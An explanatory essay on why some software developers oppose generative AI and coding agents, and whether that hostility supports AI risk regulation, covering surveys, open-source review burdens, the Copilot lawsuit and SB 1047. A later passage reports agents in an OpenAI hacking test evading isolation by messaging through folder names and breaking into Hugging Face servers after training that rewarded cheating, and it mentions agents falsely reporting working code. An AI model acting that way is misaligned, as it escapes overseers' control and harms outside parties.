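# Software developers' hostility to AI and its effect on support for AI risk regulation

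## Coding agents, open source and the politics of AI risk

The developer backlash is hostility among software developers to generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request. Software is one of the first fields in which generative AI took over a large part of the daily work, and most developers now use it. A minority dislike it, and some of them refuse to use it or to accept code that others made with it. Over the same few years, a separate campaign has grown for laws against the gravest dangers of AI, such as its use in building weapons or the loss of human control over it. The two groups often criticise the same companies, but for different reasons, and it is unclear whether the developers' anger helps the campaign.

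### From completing lines to finishing tasks

The first AI tools that programmers used widely, such as early versions of GitHub Copilot, completed code. A developer typed the start of a line or function, the tool suggested the rest, and the developer accepted it or kept typing. Each suggestion was small enough to check at a glance.

A coding agent works on a larger unit. It is an AI system that reads a body of code, writes and tests changes, and can submit them with little human help. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, give a more technical definition: a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it completes a goal. (A large language model is a system that learns from vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.)

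A coding agent works in a loop. The developer describes a task, such as adding a feature, and specifies that all the tests must pass. A surrounding program, the harness, sends this text to the model with a list of tools for searching files, editing them, and running commands and tests. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record to the model. If the new code fails to compile, the record includes the error message, and the model can attempt a fix in its next reply. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The harness can pause for the developer's permission before a risky step, but developers who trust the tool can turn this off. Some agents then open a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer must review and then accept or reject. If the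 permission checks are off, the maintainer may be the first person to read the code.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities had become harder to measure.

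The pace has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra thought the forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Estimates of horizons this long are rough, but the model that changed Cotra's mind had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On tasks at the 50 per cent horizon, about half of the attempts fail, some in ways that are hard to see without reading the code closely.

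The usual source on how many people use coding agents is the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which more than 30,000 people took in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of those who use AI use coding agents, and that 73 per cent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller poll of 1,100 people in April, in which 59 per cent used agents at work, compared with 31 per cent in the 2025 survey. In the April poll, 63 per cent rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself. *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (Our World in Data, 2026) cautions that people choose whether to answer the yearly survey and mostly hear of it through Stack Overflow's own channels, so respondents may not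 resemble developers in general.

Code repositories offer a check that does not depend on who answers a survey, because agents often leave traces such as configuration files or a line naming the agent as co-author of a change. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated in February 2026 that 22 to 29 per cent had adopted agents. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) put the share at 72 to 76 per cent for projects less than about seven months old. Both estimates could be low, since developers can turn the traces off. But the figure for new projects should be discounted, because many of them are themselves tools for AI agents, and their developers are very unlikely to refuse to use one.

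### How a change gets into an open source project

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse under a public licence. Phones, web servers and cars all run on large amounts of it. A project keeps its code in a repository, which also records every past change. Anyone may propose a change, but only the project's maintainers can accept it, and they are responsible for the project afterwards. Many of them do this work unpaid, in the evenings.

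A user of an imaginary calendar program finds that every appointment jumps by an hour when the clocks go back. The user copies the repository and traces the fault to a function that adds 24 hours to get to the next day, which is wrong on a day that has 25. The fix takes nine lines, plus a test using a date in late October. The user saves the change with a short message, uploads it and opens a pull request. The pull request appears on the project's page as a description followed by the old and new lines.

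Automated checks then compile the program and run all the project's tests, usually within minutes. If the checks pass, the change has broken nothing that the tests cover.

Then a maintainer has to review it. Nine lines are quick to read, but the maintainer also has to consider whether another function relies on the old behaviour, whether the new code works in countries where the clocks change at midnight, and whether the program already contains a function that does this properly. The maintainer also has to consider provenance, meaning where the code came from and whether its licence allows the project to use it. The maintainer leaves comments, the contributor replies and revises, and the checks run again. This can take ten minutes or several weeks. The maintainer then rejects the request or merges it. Merging makes the nine lines part of the program that every user gets with the next release.

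If contributed code corrupts somebody's calendar two years later, the contributor has probably moved on, and the user will complain to the maintainer. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the rules of uv, a tool for managing Python software: "we are responsible for any code we merge and release".

Before coding agents, the effort of writing a change limited how many requests maintainers received. Someone who submitted a working fix had generally spent hours in the code and could answer questions about it. With an agent, a one-sentence instruction can produce the fix, a test and a fluent description, and the same person can send similar requests to twenty projects in an afternoon. Reviewing each request still takes the maintainer as long as before, and may take longer because tidy code no longer suggests that the sender understands it.

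Hora and Robbes report that many projects now receive more contributions made wholly or partly with AI than they can handle. Maintainers complain in particular about AI slop, low-quality AI-generated material that others must spend time checking. Even projects that encourage AI use can share this concern. The guidelines for PyTorch, a library for building AI systems, encourage contributors to use AI but warn that without proper guidance a model easily produces pull requests that look correct and have major flaws. Some projects have banned AI use, though most projects with a written AI policy allow it. Maintainers can save some reading by having agents do part of the reviewing, but they must still decide whether to trust the agents' reviews, and they remain responsible for whatever they merge.

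### What counts as AI risk regulation

AI risk regulation is law aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI systems. This harm could come from catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of human control, where a system acts independently of its operators and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Such regulation usually requires the few companies that build these models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for dealing with those abilities, report serious incidents, and allow outside checks.

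Many other laws about AI have different purposes. Copyright law determines whether a company may train a model on other people's books or code without asking or paying. Employment law can require notice before layoffs or give workers a say in how an employer introduces AI. Rules on data centres cover land, water and electricity use. Children's safety law governs what a chatbot may do with minors. A legislature could pass strict versions of all these laws without prohibiting a company from releasing a model that gives competent help with a weapon. For example, a company could pay for all the code it trains on and still produce an equally dangerous model.

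The European Union's AI Act covers copyright and AI risk in a single chapter. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have duties that count as AI risk regulation, including evaluating the model, assessing and reducing large-scale dangers, and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

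People who oppose AI for reasons other than its safety risks can still slow its development. Enough local refusals of data centres would slow the training of large models, and large copyright damages would make training more expensive. Some safety advocates would welcome either result. But a vote against a data centre is a poor measure of support for testing models for dangerous abilities. Treating it as one assumes, without showing, that hostility to AI on other grounds leads to hostility based on its risks.

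### The political camps

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts American AI politics into six camps. Industry groups, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, argue that regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China, and they want one federal law to override state laws. Safety advocates think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on the leading developers now. AI ethics critics focus on harm that existing systems already do. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* also separates people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes from those worried about the far future. Left-wing populists object more to who controls AI than to the technology, while right-wing populists distrust the big technology companies, and both oppose data centres. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, gives the example of an AI bill that put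 the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on the same side. Gage's sixth camp, the pragmatists, works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns.

### Are hostile developers natural allies?

Hostile developers do not belong to any one of these camps, which is part of their appeal to anyone trying to build a safety coalition, an alliance of groups that support AI risk regulation for different reasons. They have used the technology and watched agents report success on code that does not work. A legislator may find that experience more persuasive than a philosopher's argument about future machines. Many of these developers also already distrust the companies that the law would bind. Some tech workers have become politically active on their own. According to Gage, one of the populist groups that spent money in the 2026 elections draws part of its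 support from AI industry employees.

But hostility to AI may not lead developers to support AI risk regulation. Those who think AI is a badly oversold autocomplete have little reason to fear that it will escape human control. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the main safety network. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, the coding agent that Stack Overflow's survey respondents use most, and developers who resent that product may not want to join a cause that its maker funds.

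The answer turns on five points:

1. How many developers are hostile, and how firmly. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) a little over a fifth took an unfavourable view of AI tools, but a dislike that goes along with daily use may not move anyone to write to a legislator.
2. What they want. A developer whose grievance is unpaid training data, a flooded review queue or a threatened job could get full satisfaction from measures that leave severe risks exactly where they were.
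3. Whether they believe the warnings. Support for a law against catastrophe is likely to be thin among people who regard talk of catastrophe as advertising for the product.
4. What craft resistance has won before. This is organised opposition by skilled workers to machines or methods that replace or cheapen their skill, and it has a record of some two centuries. If its successes were mostly terms for the workers concerned, that is a reason to expect something similar from developers.
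5. Whether general hostility to AI becomes risk law. In November 2026 American voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count, and none of those votes obliged a developer of AI models to test anything.

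## Why some developers refuse AI

Developers who refuse AI do so for reasons ranging from their enjoyment of writing code to their opposition to the politics of the companies that sell the tools. An employer or a better product could resolve some of these objections, while others imply that government should act.

Many developers who don't use AI are not hostile to it. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. About a fifth used no generative AI at work, and 38 people explained why. The most common reason was a lack of skill or time (23 per cent), followed by having no need for the tools (21 per cent) and finding them not good enough (19 per cent). Copyright and the fear of losing skills were each cited by under 10 per cent, or at most three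 people. The order of the top three reasons is also uncertain, because only about two more people gave the first than the third.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found that objections of principle were more common. It covered 868 scientists who write code for their research, most of them at American universities, in July and August 2025. Of those who had never tried AI for programming or had given it up, 210 explained why. Ethical concerns and the wish to be a self-reliant programmer each appeared in 45 answers, followed by having too little programming to do (42), wasted time (41) and inaccurate code (40). Among the answers that raised ethical concerns, 25 mentioned the environment, 24 objected to AI companies and their practices, and 13 expressed a general mistrust of AI. One answer could count under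 several headings.

Neither survey used a random sample. Giray and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and LinkedIn, and O'Brien and colleagues through research-software mailing lists and a list of University of Michigan staff. Part of the difference may also arise because an academic who writes short analysis scripts can refuse AI more easily than an employee whose manager keeps asking about it.

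### Craft and identity

Many programmers take pride in their skill at writing code and find it the enjoyable part of the job. When they use a coding agent, it writes the code and they are left to check it.

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began promoting AI tools. They found five psychological problems: distress about an uncertain future, anxiety about being held responsible for code they did not write, heavier mental work, a loss of meaning and satisfaction, and "craft identity disruption", the strain of maintaining a professional identity when AI does the work it was based on. One lead engineer said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". A software architect felt reduced to "a prompt monkey".

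All ten software engineers in the study described this disruption, as did one of the three architects. None of the three testers or five senior managers did. The result for engineers calls for some caution because the count treats a person who mentioned the disruption once the same as one who dwelt on it, and the interviewers asked directly about worries and feelings. The participants were also volunteers, and nearly all had worked in the industry for at least a decade, so they had more of an old identity to lose than a recent graduate would.

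The contrast between roles is more informative, even with such small numbers, because everyone worked for the same company during the same campaign. Alami and colleagues suggest that how much people lose depends on how far AI takes over the work that uses their expertise. The architect who felt like a prompt monkey was also delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes. The scientists fit this pattern too. Only nine of their 210 answers gave enjoyment of programming as a reason for avoiding AI, perhaps because a biologist takes pride mostly in biology rather than in programming.

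Angrier versions of the same complaint appear on forums. For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) searched Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "AI slop" in September 2025. Claude Code sorted 1,154 posts into themes, then one of the researchers checked every label and changed 234. One commenter asked what good it did to save an hour of writing code, which they enjoyed, only to spend it cleaning up after the AI. Another could see a colleague's deep understanding even in badly written code, but found none in slop. A third, nearly 40, wrote, "I used to love technology. Now I'm coming to loathe it". People who use the phrase "AI slop" have mostly made up their minds already, and Baltes and colleagues do not present their counts as shares of all developers.

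Developers who feel that AI has taken away the craft of programming may still use it. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI at the Danish company, and all ten engineers who described this loss were using Claude Code.

### Skill and the path for beginners

Programming takes practice, and people who leave it to a tool may get worse at it. A lead engineer at the Danish company starts each day by coding without AI, because "if you don't use it, you lose it". A junior colleague with two years' experience limits how much work they delegate to AI for the same reason. Some of the scientists avoided the tools altogether. One wrote of programming, "I will not learn it well if the answer is generated for me".

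The worry about beginners is more serious, because it concerns the whole profession. A Hacker News commenter in the study by Baltes and colleagues called it a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and becoming one takes years of doing the work without AI. In a post on the social network Mastodon, Worcester (2026) applied this to open source, which in Worcester's view depends on "its ability to bring new people into the community who maintain it". On this view, a beginner's first pull request is worth more than its code because the maintainer who comments on it is training a possible successor. That training fails if the beginner merely pastes the comments into an AI agent.

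Some experimental evidence supports the worry that AI erodes developers' skills. In a randomised experiment quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic concluded that using an AI assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" and found no significant gain in efficiency on average. The experiment bears on how people learn, so it is weaker evidence that experienced engineers will lose skills they already have.

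### Training on code without consent or credit

Open source authors give their code away on conditions. The most common is attribution, which requires anyone who copies the code to keep the licence with it, including the author's name and copyright notice. Suppose the calendar program's date function has such a licence. A model that learned from the function might later reproduce it line for line in a stranger's editor without the author's name, so the author would not get even the little they asked for in return for the work. One scientist in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues wrote that "the training of AI is basically theft".

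In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers took this grievance to court, suing GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model that Copilot then ran on. They alleged that the companies had trained the tools on all the public code on GitHub, and that Copilot sometimes produced near-verbatim copies of that code without the author's name or licence. The original complaint also made other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of these in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

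The main dispute was over the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. Section 1202(b) prohibits removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice, from a protected work. Tigar also dismissed this claim in his order of 24 June 2024, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists as the ruling under appeal. According to *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024), the programmers had failed to meet an "identicality" requirement, under which the work lacking the notice must be identical to the original. In September 2024 Tigar allowed them to appeal on this point before the rest of the case was over.

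The programmers lost *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), writing for the federal appeals court, accepted that they faced enough risk of harm to bring the claim. But by their own account of how Copilot works, it produces a new work that never had a copyright notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. The law would therefore cover a person who opens a file and deletes the author's name from the top, but not a model that writes something very similar from scratch.

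The programmers also tried to argue that the violation happened earlier, when the companies took in the code for training, which is closer to what most refusers object to. The court declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* (2026).

The two remaining claims, both for breach of contract, are with the lower court. Neither is for copyright infringement, so even a win would not settle whether a company needs permission to train on open source code.

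People who care about programmers' freedom disagree about whether the programmers who sued deserved to win. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) called the ruling "a big win" for internet users and programmers. Mullin argued that the suit tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations backed the programmers who sued.

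### Energy and the power of a few companies

Some developers refuse AI on environmental grounds because they think the little they would gain from it does not justify a harm that everybody shares. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social harm "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". The answers that O'Brien and colleagues print include no estimates of the energy a programming task uses, but the objection does not require a precise figure. It is weaker if the gain is large, and a small gain was easier to believe in during the summer of 2025 than it is now.

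Objections to the companies are often openly political. A contributor to Drupal, an open source system for building websites, proposed under the name ghost of drupal past that the project ban code written by large language models. In the argument that followed, the contributor said that both grandmothers had survived Nazi concentration camps while nobody spoke up, and described AI tools as the work of "fascist billionaires". "How often do you get the chance to resist fascism without risking bodily harm?" the contributor asked, adding that becoming unemployable in tech would be a small sacrifice. Worcester also believes that coding with these models helps fascists, and blames developers for being too weak to turn down a corporation's gifts. People who hold this view consider using the tools a form of complicity, so the quality of the code hardly matters to them.

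Another commenter in the Drupal thread, aporie, shared some of the unease and worried that a company loses control of its private data as soon as one developer's assistant sends it to a big technology firm. But aporie's solution was to take an open model, train it further on Drupal's code and run it on one's own machines. ghost of drupal past replied that such a model would still start from one trained at enormous expense and by the same objectionable means, and that users would soon drift back to the faster online versions. Local models do address the privacy complaint and reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but they leave objections to how the original model was made unresolved.

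### Employers' pressure and threatened jobs

Some employers require developers to use AI. Commenters in the forum study described "a huge push for teams to adopt tools like Cursor", an AI code editor. Others said executives ran the company's code through a chatbot and pasted its replies as the answer to every technical problem. The study found these posts by searching for a term for bad AI output, and the people who wrote them were angry, so the posts show that mandates exist but not how common they are.

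At the Danish company, pressure built without a mandate. Officially, teams were free to experiment. But the company also appointed "AI ambassadors" to its projects and had employees rate themselves on a scale from novice use at level 1 to work done through agents at level 5. The head of one business unit considered it progress that a developer had not written a line of code for a month. To a lead engineer, the scale felt like a push towards level 4. A test manager connected it with news of layoffs elsewhere and was sure that colleagues were "motivated to use AI by fear". Managers were also under pressure from customers and competitors to go faster. After a year, the company had still not reached its goal of having half its engineers adopt the tools.

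Fear may also keep some developers from objecting publicly. In the Drupal thread, a contributor called cainaru wrote that many people share the critics' concerns but stay silent because they fear for their careers. That is plausible, though the thread can't show how many people stay silent. In the same thread, aporie asked whether the opponents were simply developers who had lost their jobs.

The practitioners whom Giray and colleagues surveyed were less gloomy about jobs than the forum posts might suggest. They expected AI to redefine their roles rather than replace them, and were moderately concerned about a shrinking job market. Some commenters in the forum study compared AI to offshoring, in which a company gets the work done more cheaply and then pays for extra supervision to fix the faults. One looked forward to charging "a good price" for fixing AI's faulty work.

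### Which objections would survive better tools

Better tools would remove some of these objections and sharpen others.

| Ground | If the tools improve | What it could ask of government |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and wasted time | Mostly fades | Nothing |
| Loss of craft | Grows | Very little |
| Loss of skill, fewer trained beginners | Probably grows | Support for education and training |
| Training without consent or credit | Stays the same | A right to permission, credit or payment |
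| Energy use | Depends on total use | Limits or reporting rules for data centres |
| Power of a few companies | Probably grows | Competition law, support for open models |
| Tools imposed by employers | Complaints about quality fade, complaints about choice remain | A say for workers in how employers introduce AI |
| Threatened jobs | Grows | Notice of layoffs, retraining, income support |

The practical objections have probably faded already. Of the 609 AI users in the scientists' survey who named their main tool, 472 relied on a general chatbot and only nine on Claude Code. Non-users' complaints about invented functions and hours lost to debugging date from the same period. Baltes and colleagues also warn that particular failures described in the posts they studied may no longer occur.

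The Danish company first gave its engineers GitHub Copilot, but dropped it after three months because they disliked the quality of its code. The engineers who told Alami and colleagues that they no longer felt they had authored their work were talking about its replacement, which they thought was powerful. Their complaint was about losing their craft rather than about code quality, and a still better agent would leave them even less to write.

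The concern about lost skill is harder to settle. If a tool became so reliable that nobody had to check its code, losing the ability to check it would matter less. Until then, as tools improve, the people who must catch the remaining errors get less practice, and those errors become harder to find. The effect on energy use is also uncertain. Each reply from a model may use less electricity in the future, but an agent calls the model many times during one task, and developers who trust it will give it more tasks.

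Developers who object to AI on copyright grounds have the clearest reason to want new law. The September ruling strengthened that reason, because programmers who want credit for their code are now less likely to get it under the existing statute. The objection to corporate power comes closest to an argument for AI risk regulation, but breaking up the AI companies or funding open models would address it more directly than testing the companies' models.

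Most developers who refuse AI have not appealed to the government. Worcester wanted other developers to say no, ghost of drupal past asked a project's maintainers for a ban, and the engineer at the Danish company who felt pushed towards level 4 wanted clearer rules from the employer. The Copilot plaintiffs did go to court, but they asked it to apply an existing law from 1998.

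## Why some developers oppose AI risk regulation

The developers who reject AI risk regulation outright include people who hate AI and people who build it for a living. Some regard warnings of catastrophe as advertising for the product. Others expect rules on powerful models to burden open-source projects and protect the largest companies. Either way, they suspect that these companies benefit from public fear.

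### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". An early example came from criticism of social media. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow took up the word that year, and how he mocks the "mind-control ray" that Meta's chief executive keeps offering to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds reinforces the company's claim to investors that its advertising works.

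Richard Seymour applies the idea to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The article was written in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic warning of human extinction and a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Seymour does not doubt that both are sincere, but argues that the warning helps the company. It suggests that a machine that could kill everyone must also be worth an enormous investment, and it gives careful people a reason to build the machine before careless ones do. Fears of this kind were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015.

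Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion about goals. Researchers say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off because this way of talking predicts its output fairly well. But Seymour argues that a language model has no more purpose of its own than a thermostat, and that the predicted behaviour is just a regular result of how engineers built it. In Seymour's view, people who warn of extinction treat this figure of speech as a real cause, which can then produce further goals such as hoarding resources or deceiving people.

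*Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025), a post on security researcher MalwareTech's blog, makes a more mundane version of this argument. It says that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly any intellectual task, helps executives explain to shareholders why they spent another $10 billion without a return. It also calls the spending logical for executives. If AGI never arrives, every rival will have wasted similar sums, but if it does, a large technology company without it would be ruined.

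Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, call wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat, as opposed to an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at an institute that promotes ethical AI, says that such warnings distract both regulators and the public.

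*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how a regulator could focus on the wrong danger. It discusses "emotion AI", software meant to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to be very good. A ban written for that danger would have missed employers and police who were already using the software, with poor results, to judge job applicants and suspects. Campaigners persuaded the drafters to focus on those uses instead. A developer who sees human extinction from AI as a similar fantasy has a principled reason to oppose a law meant to prevent it, even while wanting other laws that AI companies would hate.

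Some critics of AI think hype is the wrong target. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that AI is a set of political projects and that ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems. An employer can use a mediocre tool to cut wages, and a good tool would work at least as well for that purpose.

### The reply from the left

The best-known answer appeared in the same magazine a day after Seymour's essay. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) grants that the suspicion is reasonable. Silicon Valley recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of disaster, from overpopulation to runaway nanotechnology, did not come true. But Phillips points out that a wolf does come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips argues that false alarms are a reason to check the next one carefully, and that a plausible story about the alarmist's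 motives is not a substitute for checking.

Phillips's list of failed prophecies also includes Y2K, the fear that computers would crash at the start of 2000. Programmers may find that an odd choice, because many of them spent the late 1990s fixing the underlying bug.

Phillips then points out that many of the people giving the warnings are academics, regulators and whistleblowers with nothing to sell. The governor of the Bank of England has warned about the risk to banking systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute has shifted its focus towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is not promoting Silicon Valley either, plans a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Phillips adds that a reader can find extinction implausible and still conclude that the dangers are much larger than the talk of criti-hype suggests.

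Seymour's point about business still partly holds. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so two months of talk about extinction had not frightened investors away. This is only weak evidence that the talk attracted them, since the company also had fast-growing products to sell. People who fear catastrophe can evidently share the critics' low opinion of the companies. The day before the sale, safety campaigners published a statement condemning Anthropic's own risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have now signed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

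### Do extinction stories crowd out other concerns?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

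Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

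The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
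| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value accounts for the striking results that testing many hypotheses produces by chance, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven changes were increases. The exception was a fall in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. It only just missed the threshold in May, so it is some evidence of a real fall, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

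This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. But critics like Baker were also talking about regulators, and a legislature, unlike a survey respondent, has limited hours and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of coverage.

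### "Spicy autocomplete"

Many people who dismiss the warnings also believe that the technology barely works. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" and cites similar claims in several left-wing magazines. The usual argument is that a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot understand anything. Kagan-Kans traces the argument's popularity to a 2021 paper by Bender and others that compared such models to parrots, and thinks the view was perhaps defensible in 2023.

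The view that AI can do little because it only predicts the next word is much harder to defend now. Next-word prediction is how a model produces output, and knowing this tells us little about what the output can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The model's training data contained no proof to copy. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

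Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, considered much of the anti-AI feeling among programmers justified, but warned in January that those who believed AI was useless to them were taking "a very real risk" with their careers. AI agents still fail often enough to infuriate the people who clean up after them, but a tool that is unreliable on ordinary pull requests can still be capable of serious harm.

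Events over the summer also tested Seymour's thermostat. In July, OpenAI gave agents running on unreleased models a test of hacking skill. According to The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave each other messages in folder names. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and gained administrator access to several of its server clusters.

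The Batch describes agents trying to pass a test, not a machine uprising. OpenAI blamed impossible tasks and training that had rewarded cheating, which Seymour could fairly call an ordinary result of bad engineering. But the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers whether or not they had real goals. Much of the case for AI risk regulation doesn't depend on such goals, only on the claim that training can produce dangerous behaviour that nobody intended.

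Companies do exaggerate what AI can do, and this harms people, so a more modest version of criti-hype still holds up. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* says that employers use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and heavier workloads, and that some firms that claimed to have replaced people with AI quietly hired them back. This is a good reason to doubt companies' claims about AI layoffs, but it has little bearing on whether a model can break into a server.

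### The open source objection and SB 1047

Developers who think the models are powerful may still oppose laws about them because they want to protect open source. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. They can then run the model on their own machines, study it, and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further for a particular purpose. These developers worry partly about the cost of complying with the laws. A company with thousands of employees can pay for auditors and lawyers, but a start-up or a group of volunteers may give up. Rules intended to improve safety would then leave the technology with the few companies that many developers already distrust.

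This argument had its biggest test in California in 2024, over state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. The final version covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Other duties included getting an outside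 audit every year and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected jointly with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models. The prominent AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng also objected. They feared that the original developer of an open model would be held responsible for what other people did with it, and that companies would therefore stop releasing open models. University researchers and small firms, who can't afford to train large models of their own, would then lose the ones they relied on.

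Wiener accepted several changes over the summer. People who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developers. Developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. Wiener also dropped a proposed new agency and criminal penalties for false statements. He replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

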